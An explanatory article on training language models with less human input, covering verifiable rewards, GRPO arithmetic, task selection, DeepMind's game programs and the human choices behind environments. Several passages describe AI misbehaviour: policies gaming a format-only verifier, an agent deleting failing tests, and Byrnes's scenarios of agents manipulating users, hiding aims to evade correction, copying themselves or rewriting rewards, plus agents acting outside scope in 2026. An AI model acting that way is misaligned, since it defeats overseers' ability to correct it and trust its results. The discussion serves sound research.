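# Training AI with less human input: from human-designed tasks to self-generated experience

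## How a model learns from tasks, environments and rewards

Training with less human input is a family of machine-learning methods in which an AI model supplies part of the material it learns from. A model that learns by trial and error needs something to attempt and a score for each attempt. People have usually written the questions, built the software in which the model acts, and decided what counts as success. In newer methods, the model does some of this work. It may score its own answers, write its own problems or generate the simulated settings in which it practises. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

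### From human text to automatic checks

A language model starts with pretraining, learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of mostly human-written text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, reports that its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. It argues that the base model can already produce plausible solutions because this data contains so much mathematics and code, and that later training finds the good solutions and makes them more likely. If so, much of the skill comes from human text, even in a system that sees no human examples after pretraining. Many developers do add such examples in a stage called supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked answers.

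In reinforcement learning, the model produces an attempt and receives a numerical score for it, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that attempts like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. The model in this role is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use its predictions to reward the policy's new answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer, such as a comparison with a known result, a suite of software tests or a proof checker.

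*Tulu 3* (2024), an open account of how to train a language model after pretraining, introduced the name RLVR. Its verifiers gave 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the score of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while that of the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

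### One training step on one question

Suppose this question is drawn from the training set: a baker fills six trays with twelve rolls each and sells 45 rolls; how many remain? The question is a task, and the task distribution determines which tasks the policy is given and how often.

The policy assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so sampling from it several times gives different texts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The verifier here extracts the final number from each rollout, compares it with the stored answer, 27, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1.

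The next step turns these scores into an update. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others on the same question by computing an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1.

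| Rollout | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72; 72 − 45 = 27 | 27 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 × 12 = 62; 62 − 45 = 17 | 17 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 72 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 45 rolls are 3 trays and 9 rolls; 36 − 9 = 27 | 27 | 1 | +1 |

(Some code divides by the number of rollouts minus one when it computes the standard deviation. The advantages then come out at about ±0.87, with the same signs.)

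For each rollout, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that would make that exact text more likely. A positive advantage raises the probability of the text and a negative one lowers it. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the good steps of a failed attempt. Rollouts 1 and 3 open with the same correct multiplication, but one has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so their effects on that step roughly cancel. Together, the two rollouts make the model more likely to go on to the subtraction and less likely to stop at 72. A rollout that reached 27 through two errors that offset each other would also earn +1, because this verifier checks only the final number.

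GRPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. It clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy produced the rollout, and it adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy. The clipping matters most when the rollouts are out of date. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and used each batch of rollouts for 32 successive updates. Runs with a clipped ratio finished level with the standard run, while those without one lost 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

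An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need. The scores can come from any source. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model and sampled 64 rollouts for each question.

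### Which tasks carry a signal

If all four rollouts had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the baker's question would have contributed nothing to the update. The same would have happened if all four had succeeded. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact relationship for right-or-wrong rewards. With k correct rollouts out of G, the update points from the incorrect rollouts towards the correct ones, and its strength scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. For four rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.5 when two are correct, about 0.43 when one or three are correct, and zero when none or all are correct.

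The usefulness of a task depends on its solve rate, the share of rollouts that succeed. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous (all succeed or all fail) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. If it solves a problem half the time, a group of four is unanimous one time in eight. Unanimous groups are more common in real collections, because many of the problems are too easy or too hard for the model. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% with eight rollouts per problem on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

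The division in the formula is disputed because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias and removes the division. The advantages in the example would then be +0.5 and −0.5. A group whose answers all receive the same reward would still contribute nothing.

Hou's experiments show that a small change in the prompt can determine whether a training run has a signal to learn from. With a prompt that described the answer format but gave no worked examples, the untrained model got 0.08% of GSM8K questions right. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts is entirely wrong 99.4% of the time, and a run of 200 steps would yield about 40 informative groups out of 6,400. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to carry a signal. Training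 for 200 steps with 32 questions each then raised accuracy from between 21% and 23% to between 47% and 50%. A third prompt, containing only the question, started at 0.23%. One of its two runs climbed to 8.9% in 80 steps and the other reached only 1.3%, apparently because so few early rollouts were correct that which ones shaped the policy depended on chance. This is a small study of one model, but the arithmetic holds for any policy. Reinforcement learning of this kind amplifies successes that the policy already produces occasionally.

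The verifier needs as much care as the prompt. Hou also deliberately weakened the verifier and measured true accuracy after 80 steps. With an exact verifier, the model reached 44.4%. Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random caused no measurable loss, with two runs reaching 42.1% and 45.9%. Random reversals narrow the average gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers without changing which is higher, and dividing by the standard deviation largely restores the scale. A verifier that checked only the answer's format did far more damage. The model learned to produce the format 97% of the time, but its accuracy ended at 26.0% and 22.5%. Random errors in a reward tend to average out over many rollouts, whereas a reward that measures the wrong thing trains the policy toward a different goal.

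### Tasks with more than one step

In the baker's question the environment hardly matters, because the attempt ends once the policy writes an answer. A policy that repairs a software bug has to open files, edit code and run tests. Its environment is the file system and the code interpreter, which respond to each action, and the policy's next action depends on the response. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the single answer as the special case in which the sequence of actions has length one. When the sequence is longer, a rollout is the whole chain of actions and responses, and a reward at the end has to apply to every decision in the chain. The policy's experience consists of the tasks, the environment and the attempts they produce.

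### Why developers want less human input

The simplest reason to grade answers automatically is that people would take too long. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. The training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. These figures from *DeepSeek-R1* imply about 5.3 million rollouts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. A person who spent one minute grading each would need about 89,000 hours. A verifier can grade them automatically, but only if the tasks come with a checkable answer or a set of tests, so the work shifts to preparing those tasks. For work without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek-AI went back to human annotation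 and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because the policy can learn to exploit a reward that comes from another model.

The other practical problem is the difficulty of the tasks, which more money does not solve. Yang and colleagues note that as tasks approach or pass the level of experts, the people who evaluate the answers may need a model's help to find the errors. An expert who cannot tell a sound proof from a subtly flawed one cannot supply a useful reward.

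David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data limits what a model can learn. They claim that models have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that this data cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. They also see human judgement as a limit, since a model that learns from raters' opinions cannot discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. They propose that systems learn from experience, which is data a system generates by interacting with an environment and which can keep improving as the system does.

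This is a forecast and a research programme, and some parts are better supported than others. The argument about raters is sound wherever human opinion is the only source of reward. The essay also calls the slowdown of learning from human data demonstrable, but gives no measurement of it. Its best recent example is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence that a system can greatly expand on human data in a field where software can check every step, but weaker evidence that it can do without the human proofs or the checker. Silver also has a commercial interest in the thesis. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, announces that the investment firm Sequoia is backing his new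 company, which aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pretraining.

Whether the thesis holds depends on three questions. The first is which inputs to the training step a developer can automate while leaving the others unchanged. The second is which choices people still make, however much the model takes over. A claim that a system trains "without human data" may omit these choices. The third and hardest is whether a model that writes its own tasks and scores its own answers can widen what it trains on, and eventually what it can do, or only becomes more reliable at what it could already do.

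## Listing what people supply: reward and experience as separate inputs

The policy was given three things it did not make: the baker's question, a place to answer it, and a stored result to compare the answer with. In the mathematics of training, any one of these can be automated without changing the other two, but in practice a change to one often forces a change to another.

### The objective and its three parts

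Reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to raise its expected reward:

J(π) = E[ R(q, τ) ], where q is a task drawn from D and τ is a rollout of the policy π on q in M

D is the task distribution, M is the environment and R is the reward. E stands for the average reward over many attempts by the policy, each at a task drawn from D. For tasks with several steps, Yang and colleagues write a longer version that adds up the rewards from each step and can give later rewards less weight.

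An invented example shows how much J depends on the three inputs. Suppose D is half the baker's question and half a harder one, and the policy solves the baker's question 50% of the time and the harder one 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.30. The other rows of the table each change one input and keep the policy's weights fixed.

| What changes | Average reward, baker's question | Average reward, harder question | J |
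|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D: nine draws in ten are the baker's question | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| M: the policy can now call a calculator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| R: the verifier checks only the answer's format | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The policy is equally good at arithmetic in every row. A rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence of progress when the loop chooses its own tasks or scores its own answers, because reward can rise without the policy improving.

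The update rule works with any choice of the three. The probability of a rollout is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the policy takes each action, and the probability that the environment responds as it does. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on the weights, so the environment's terms drop out when the algorithm computes the direction of change:

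gradient of J = E[ R(q, τ) × the sum over steps of the gradient of log π(action | history) ]

The algorithm needs a supply of tasks, something that responds to actions, and a numerical reward at the end, but it does not need a formula for any of them. A developer can replace a file of questions with a program that writes questions, or a real website with a simulated one, without changing the training code.

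A developer can keep a set of questions, discard the stored answers and score attempts some other way. But replacing the questions also makes the stored answers useless, because each answer belongs to one question. The developer then needs a check that works on problems nobody has solved, such as a proof checker. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that generated tasks cannot support learning unless something can evaluate the outcome.

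The word "experience" also causes confusion. In on-policy training, which includes GRPO in its usual form, the model always generates its own attempts, so it "learns from its own experience" no matter who supplied the tasks. "Fixed experience" in this field means that the tasks and the environment are fixed. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a success for replacing expert data with self-generated data. DeepSeek replaced the worked solutions, but people still supplied the questions, along with reference answers or tests to check the model's attempts.

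### Collecting experience before choosing a reward

Older research on reinforcement learning separated reward from experience more completely than most work on language models does. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that first explores without any reward. Someone then specifies a reward, and the agent has to compute a good policy for it from the data it has already collected. The guarantee of a good policy covers any number of rewards, including ones an adversary picks.

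The setting is a small, finite world with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. A policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. For each state and time step, the algorithm creates a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It trains policies to collect each of these rewards, then runs the policies at random and records where each action led. It uses these records to estimate the probability of moving from each state to every other. Once the real reward is given, an ordinary planning method uses these estimates to find a good enough policy. The algorithm can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they add almost nothing to any policy's expected total reward.

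The number of exploratory episodes grows as H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. If the reward is specified in advance, H²SA/ε² is enough. Leaving the reward unspecified therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by S, or about a hundred in a world of a hundred states. Intuitively, an agent with a known reward only has to estimate one number for each action in each state, which is how good the consequences are on average, whereas an agent that must be ready for any reward has to estimate the probability of every possible next state.

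Later algorithms have narrowed the gap in H. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives H³S²A/ε² as the best known rate for arbitrary rewards. The rate is lower by a factor of S, at H³SA/ε², when the agent only has to prepare for a limited set of rewards that it has not yet seen.

None of these numbers carries over to a language model, whose states are pieces of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of a thousand tokens. A model cannot visit them all, so it has to explore selectively and needs some guidance about which texts to try.

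Two experimental methods use the same separation on a more realistic scale. The first, *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017), changes the goal after the attempt. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to one spot but pushes it to another. The attempt earns no reward, but it would have been a success if the second spot had been the goal. The method relabels the record with that goal and trains on it. In one test, the agent had to turn a row of binary switches into a target pattern, flipping one at a time, and received no reward until the whole pattern matched. A standard algorithm failed with more than 13 switches, but with relabelling it handled 50. Random attempts at a long pattern almost never succeed, so without relabelling the agent gets no reward signal to learn from, as when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong.

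*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats and colleagues, 2022) reused the same experience with different rewards. In this project, called ExORL, the researchers recorded exploration algorithms controlling simulated bodies without a assigned task. They then scored the same recordings for different tasks, such as standing, walking and running, and trained a policy for each from the recordings alone. On this varied data, a standard algorithm matched or beat methods designed for learning from fixed records. People still wrote the reward functions, and the method works only if the reward can be calculated from the recordings.

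Relabelling of this kind requires off-policy training, which uses attempts from a different policy. A developer using GRPO can rescore old answers with a better verifier, but those answers become less useful as the policy diverges from the one that produced them.

### A ladder of human supervision

Yang and colleagues sort current methods for language models along the same two axes, reward and experience, and combine them into a five-level scale.

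| Level | What drives learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person supplies an answer, preference or judgement for each training instance | Preference labels in RLHF; the answer key for a set of mathematics problems |
| L1 | A reusable evaluator applies human criteria to many attempts | The reward model in RLHF; a language model that grades against a rubric |
| L2 | The reward comes from the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, available references or events in the environment, while the tasks mostly come from outside | Rewarding the most common answer to a fixed question |
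| L3 | The system generates, discovers or reorganises tasks and environments during learning, within goals and limits that people set | A model that writes problems for itself |
| L4 | Rewards, experience and policy adapt to one another, while people supply intent, safety limits and independent oversight | An ideal that Yang and colleagues describe |

Yang and colleagues place DeepSeek-R1's training on checked answers at L0 because every new question needs its own answer or tests. This may surprise readers who know DeepSeek-R1 as the model that learned to reason without human examples. Fixed rules that can score any number of new attempts require much less recurring human work, even if people wrote the rules.

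The ladder records who must keep supplying inputs during training. Yang and colleagues say that it does not measure capability, reliability, alignment, or how much human knowledge went into the system before training. A model trained at L3 can be worse at mathematics than one trained at L0. The levels describe sources of supervision rather than whole systems, so ordinary RLHF falls under two levels at once.

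A list of what enters a system from outside is more informative than a single level, which can mislead anyone judging a product claim. A system labeled L3 may generate new tasks but still run them in an environment that engineers built by hand, which the label doesn't show. The label also omits new weaknesses: rewards based on agreement can reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently, and generated tasks can be invalid or too similar.

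### Four kinds of external grounding

External grounding is information that enters the training loop from something the policy's weights do not determine. It comes in four kinds, and one source often supplies more than one kind.

Checks determine whether an attempt succeeded. Examples include answer keys, test suites, proof checkers and the final score of a game. Content is material to learn from or work on, such as web pages, textbooks, program code and records of expert play. Goals determine what the system tries to do, based on a user's request, a set of exam questions or a developer's decision to train on geometry. Dynamics determine what happens after an action, as the laws of physics do for a robot and a code interpreter does for a program.

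An interpreter supplies dynamics because it runs any valid program and returns the output. It can also serve as a check once someone has specified what the output should be. It never supplies a goal, so a model that writes programs for it can produce endless correct but pointless ones. A document supplies plenty of content and may suggest goals, but it cannot check whether a new answer is right.

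Silver and Sutton stress that an agent without grounding, however sophisticated, becomes an echo chamber of existing human knowledge. They propose using real-world data so that the agent can test the assumptions it inherited. Their argument supports getting checks and dynamics from outside the model, but it doesn't support the idea that a model can keep improving from its own output alone.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

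Four game-playing programs from DeepMind, the London laboratory where Silver then worked, are the best-known case of removing human input in stages. The first, AlphaGo, began by imitating people. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a neural network trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players learned to predict their next move 57% of the time. This network then improved by playing against itself, and DeepMind trained another to predict the winner. AlphaGo combined both with a search through possible continuations.

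AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only from self-play. During each game it searched ahead from the current position, then trained its network to predict both the moves the search preferred and the eventual winner. The better network in turn improved the next search. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same kind of network on human games in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). That network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

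AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented in 2018, applied one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. MuZero, by Schrittwieser and colleagues (2020), learned the model it used to look ahead and also played Atari video games.

| Program | Removed at this step | What people still supplied | Training | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | – | Expert games, hand-designed board features, the rules | 30 million human positions, then self-play | 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui; a later version won 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
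| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games and most hand-designed features | The rules, the scoring method, the board's symmetries | 4.9 million games in three days; a larger version played 29 million in 40 days | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee; the larger version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero | The use of symmetries and other devices specific to Go | The rules of each game, and a way to encode boards and moves | 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours, 140 million of Go in 13 days | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish; won 91% against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero |
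| MuZero | The rules inside the search | A simulator that applied the rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and returned the score | One million batches of 2,048 positions for each board game; 20 billion frames for each Atari game | Matched AlphaZero at the board games; median score on 57 Atari games about 20 times the human reference level |

The inputs that disappear further down the table are mostly content. The dynamics, goals and checks stay because the rules of a board game determine what each move does, what counts as winning, and who has won. MuZero played its games in a simulator that enforced every rule, although its search worked without them and it is often described as having mastered the games without knowing the rules. In the objective, DeepMind changed how the policy chose its moves and left M and R as they were.

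Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable. A Go program playing an opponent of equal strength has about an even chance of winning, however strong it becomes, and even chances carry the strongest signal, as calculated in the previous section. The scoring remains exact at every level of play. When a language model writes its own questions, neither suitable difficulty nor exact scoring is guaranteed.

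Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this generation did not move from simulators, where the reward is single and precise, to open-ended problems, where rewards are multiple and imprecise. Human data filled that gap, which is why it became so central to language models.

### The same inventory for language models

A similar table for language models has an entry that never empties.

| Input | RLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Label-free reward on fixed questions | Proposer–solver loop |
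|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Trained on human text, then usually on human-written answers | Trained on human text | Trained on human text | Trained on human text |
| Tasks | Requests that people wrote or selected | Questions with known answers or tests | Questions without their answers | Problems that the model writes, in a format people chose |
| Environment | Usually a single reply | A single reply; a compiler for code | A single reply | Often a single reply, sometimes with a code interpreter |
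| Check | A reward model fitted to human comparisons | Reference answers and tests | The model's confidence or the agreement among its answers | An interpreter, or the model's own judgement |
| Enters from outside during training | Requests and the judgements built into the reward model | Questions and checks | Questions | The interpreter's results, or nothing |
| Ladder level | L0 and L1 | L0 | L2 | L3 |

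The two columns on the right cover many designs. Those in the label-free column often reward whichever answer the model gives most often. In the proposer–solver column, the model alternates between writing problems and solving them. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, for instance, uses a code interpreter to check both the problems and the solutions. If the model also judges its own answers, the last column describes a closed loop, which receives no new information after training begins.

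Even that loop starts from a model trained on human text, from which it has learned facts, methods, what a mathematics problem looks like, and which problems people find worth solving. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random weights because random legal moves still make a game of Go, with a winner at the end. A proposer not trained on human writing would produce random tokens instead of questions in a language that a person or an interpreter could read.

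The word "zero" refers to a different missing input in each system's name. AlphaGo Zero used no expert games, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner trains without a prepared set of problems. Only AlphaGo Zero began with an untrained network, and people still gave it the rules of Go.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to skip pretraining, which would remove the starting model as well. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Those methods depended on the game's rules for the goal and the score, so applying them outside games requires another source for both.

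### Who steers the reward

Silver and Sutton propose building rewards from measured consequences. They call such rewards grounded, and contrast them with human prejudgement. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is supplying a grounded reward, because the report measures the recipe's result. Grounded rewards can also come from many other measurements, including exam results, energy use and heart rates.

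A measurement on its own is a poor guide to what a particular user wants, so they suggest a second neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone who asks to become fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. In simplified form:

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps

Learning then happens at two levels. The agent changes its behaviour to earn more of this reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the weights w. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, and expect a small amount of human data to direct a large amount of autonomous learning. They also present it as a safety feature. If an agent told to make paperclips began using up the world's resources, signs of human concern would change the reward before the damage went too far. They add that this does not guarantee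 that the agent's aims will perfectly match what people intend.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align agents of this kind, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience, but objects that every reward in the proposal would encourage behaviour that nobody wants. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a user's Spanish results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights in the reward, even a hundred of them, does not help if every setting is dangerous.

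Byrnes accepts that the usual remedy of watching the agent, switching it off when it misbehaves and repairing the reward works today, and he expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the repair and try to avoid it, for example by hiding its aims. He also points out that such an agent judges a plan by the reward it has learned to expect, which can differ from the real reward. The real reward corrects that prediction only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its reward function.

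His argument also applies to the starting model. Byrnes thinks that today's language models behave tolerably well largely because they inherit human habits from human text. An agent that learned everything from rewards would not inherit those habits. On this view, the starting model, which is the entry that is never empty in the table above, supplies habits of behavior as well as knowledge, and a developer who removes it has to replace it with something else.

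The proposal's defenders have several possible answers. In podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he does not claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research, but he expects a system that responds to human distress to be more adaptable and perhaps safer than current ones. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes's post links to the exchange. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming before they can build extremely capable systems, so a solution would exist by the time such systems became dangerous. Byrnes answers that ordinary debugging can teach current models not to cheat flagrantly, but that he worries about future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

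Another possible answer is that a reward doesn't have to be a crude formula. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes traces the danger to reward functions being "written in code, not in natural language". But developers already use language models to grade answers against written criteria, and Silver and Sutton's reward is a neural network that takes into account what the user says. Byrnes had already addressed this answer in his first post, where he argues that a learned reward can still be gamed, though in a different way.

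The gaming part of the objection has good support, since Hou's format-only verifier led astray a small model that couldn't plan against anyone. The prediction of catastrophe depends on how well future agents will foresee and evade correction, and Byrnes supports it with argument rather than experiment. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on people intervening in time, but their essay warns that agents acting alone over long periods leave people fewer chances to do so. The proposal also never specifies a reward function closely enough to test, so Byrnes asks them to publish one in pseudocode.

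## Setting up fixed tasks and environments: the choices people keep

When tasks and environments are fixed, training can reward a skill only if some task calls for it and the environment allows it. The builder therefore shapes the result through many small decisions before training starts.

### Choosing the tasks

A builder first picks the domains. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the questions behind its reinforcement learning, all of them in Chinese or English.

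| Domain | Questions | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international Olympiads | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug repairs | Algorithm puzzles; faults that users reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code | Test suites |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions: 46.5% chemistry, 30.7% biology, 15.5% physics, the rest on other topics | Match with the correct option |
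| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers from the web and computer-generated puzzles | Match with a known answer |
| General | 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness | Writing, editing, factual questions, role play | Two reward models |

DeepSeek-AI used the general questions only to train DeepSeek-R1, the more readable successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It chose problems partly for how easily they could be checked, and left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A model trained on these 26,000 problems is therefore rewarded for reaching the right final answer but not for arguing rigorously.

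How often the policy trains on each task also matters, because J weights every task by its frequency. If DeepSeek-AI drew each of its 88,000 reasoning questions equally often, mathematics made up 30% of training, code 28%, science 25% and logic 17%. The published figures don't show whether it did. DeepSeek-AI counts DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes through the data, which at 32 questions a step implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number in the table.

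Tasks taken from existing sources still depend on human work. For one collection of 7,655 programming problems, the contest sites did not publish their test cases, so DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek-AI then used submissions known to be correct to remove faulty tests, and kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. The resulting verifier is automatic, but it depends on a record of earlier attempts at the same problems. Exam and contest questions nearly always have an answer and supply the facts needed to find it, so a policy trained on them gets little practice at noticing that a question is incomplete.

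Writing problems takes less human work with templates, which are fixed patterns with slots for names and numbers. As a template, the baker's question would yield thousands of variants, and a program could compute every answer. Each variant still takes one multiplication and one subtraction, so the policy can learn that sequence without learning to decide which operations a new problem needs.

The range of difficulty determines which tasks provide a training signal at the start. A builder can estimate each task's solve rate with the untrained policy and remove tasks it almost always or almost never solves, but this also discards hard tasks that the policy would have begun to solve later in the run. Without enough deduplication, problems with many near-copies dominate training, but removing too many near-copies also removes the small variations that teach a policy which details matter. The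 builder should also check the training tasks for overlap with the test questions, since any overlap inflates the final score.

The answer format has to suit the verifier. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published a complete training system in *DAPO*, including 17,000 mathematics problems. They selected problems from the web and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer became an integer, because a program can compare integers reliably, whereas one formula can take many equivalent forms. One problem originally asked for the smallest possible value of x, which is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version states that the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The policy therefore no longer has to find the form of the answer itself.

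Multiple-choice questions have a different drawback, which is that they can reward guessing. A policy that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If it guessed in groups of 16, the size DeepSeek-AI used, 99% of the groups would contain both right and wrong answers. Those groups would look informative, but their advantages would reward only luck and add noise to the update.

### Building the environment

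An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, needs a complete environment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, the rule that leads from one state to the next, what the agent observes, and the reward. For an agent that repairs software, the builder might face these choices:

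| Choice | What it decides | What it hides from training |
|---|---|---|
| Action space | Whether the agent can edit any file or only submit one patch | Repairs that need an action outside the list |
| Tools | Whether it has a search function, a debugger or a test runner | Work with other tools, or with none |
| Libraries | Which software packages the system contains, in which versions | Faults that appear only in other versions |
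| Observations | How much of the files and error messages the agent sees | Clues beyond the cut-off |
| Horizon | How many steps or tokens an attempt may take | Solutions that take longer |
| Resets | The state in which every attempt starts | The lasting effects of a careless action, because a reset wipes them out |
| Network access and permissions | Which outside systems the agent can read or change | Live services that change or fail |

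Some of these choices also affect the reward. If the agent is allowed to edit the test files, it can earn the full reward by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

Li and colleagues explain that developers use simulations because practice in the real setting is expensive, can be dangerous, and is impossible to repeat exactly. But simulations take a lot of work to build by hand and cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Li and colleagues also find that existing environments are poorly suited to several agents acting at once, so agents trained in them get little practice at cooperating or competing.

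The horizon has a large effect even on plain question answering, where it limits the length of the answer. DeepSeek-AI capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that step. Someone who didn't know the limit had been raised might mistake the jump in the training curve for a sudden advance in reasoning.

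Designers who limit the length of an attempt also have to decide how to score one that reaches the limit. They usually count it as a failure, which penalises sound reasoning for being long. Yu and colleagues instead left these attempts out of the training update, and their model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 30% to 36%. They later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the cut-off at 20,480.

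An agent's permissions determine how far the effects of an unwanted action can spread. Laboratories paused some training environments in 2026 after agents acted outside their intended scope. Restricting network access reduces this risk, but the agent then trains on copies of services that may behave differently from the real ones.

### Choosing the starting model and the prompt

The starting model and the prompt template (the fixed text around every question) determine which attempts are likely enough for training to reinforce. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with each part in its own tags. A format reward has the same weight as the accuracy reward.

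*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* measured the effect of the prompt template before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 0.0% on five benchmarks with DeepSeek's template, 26.5% with a template made for Qwen's mathematical models, and 38.2% with the bare question. The paper suggests that Alibaba pretrained the model on questions and answers joined into continuous text, so that a bare question already prompts an answer. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check this hypothesis.

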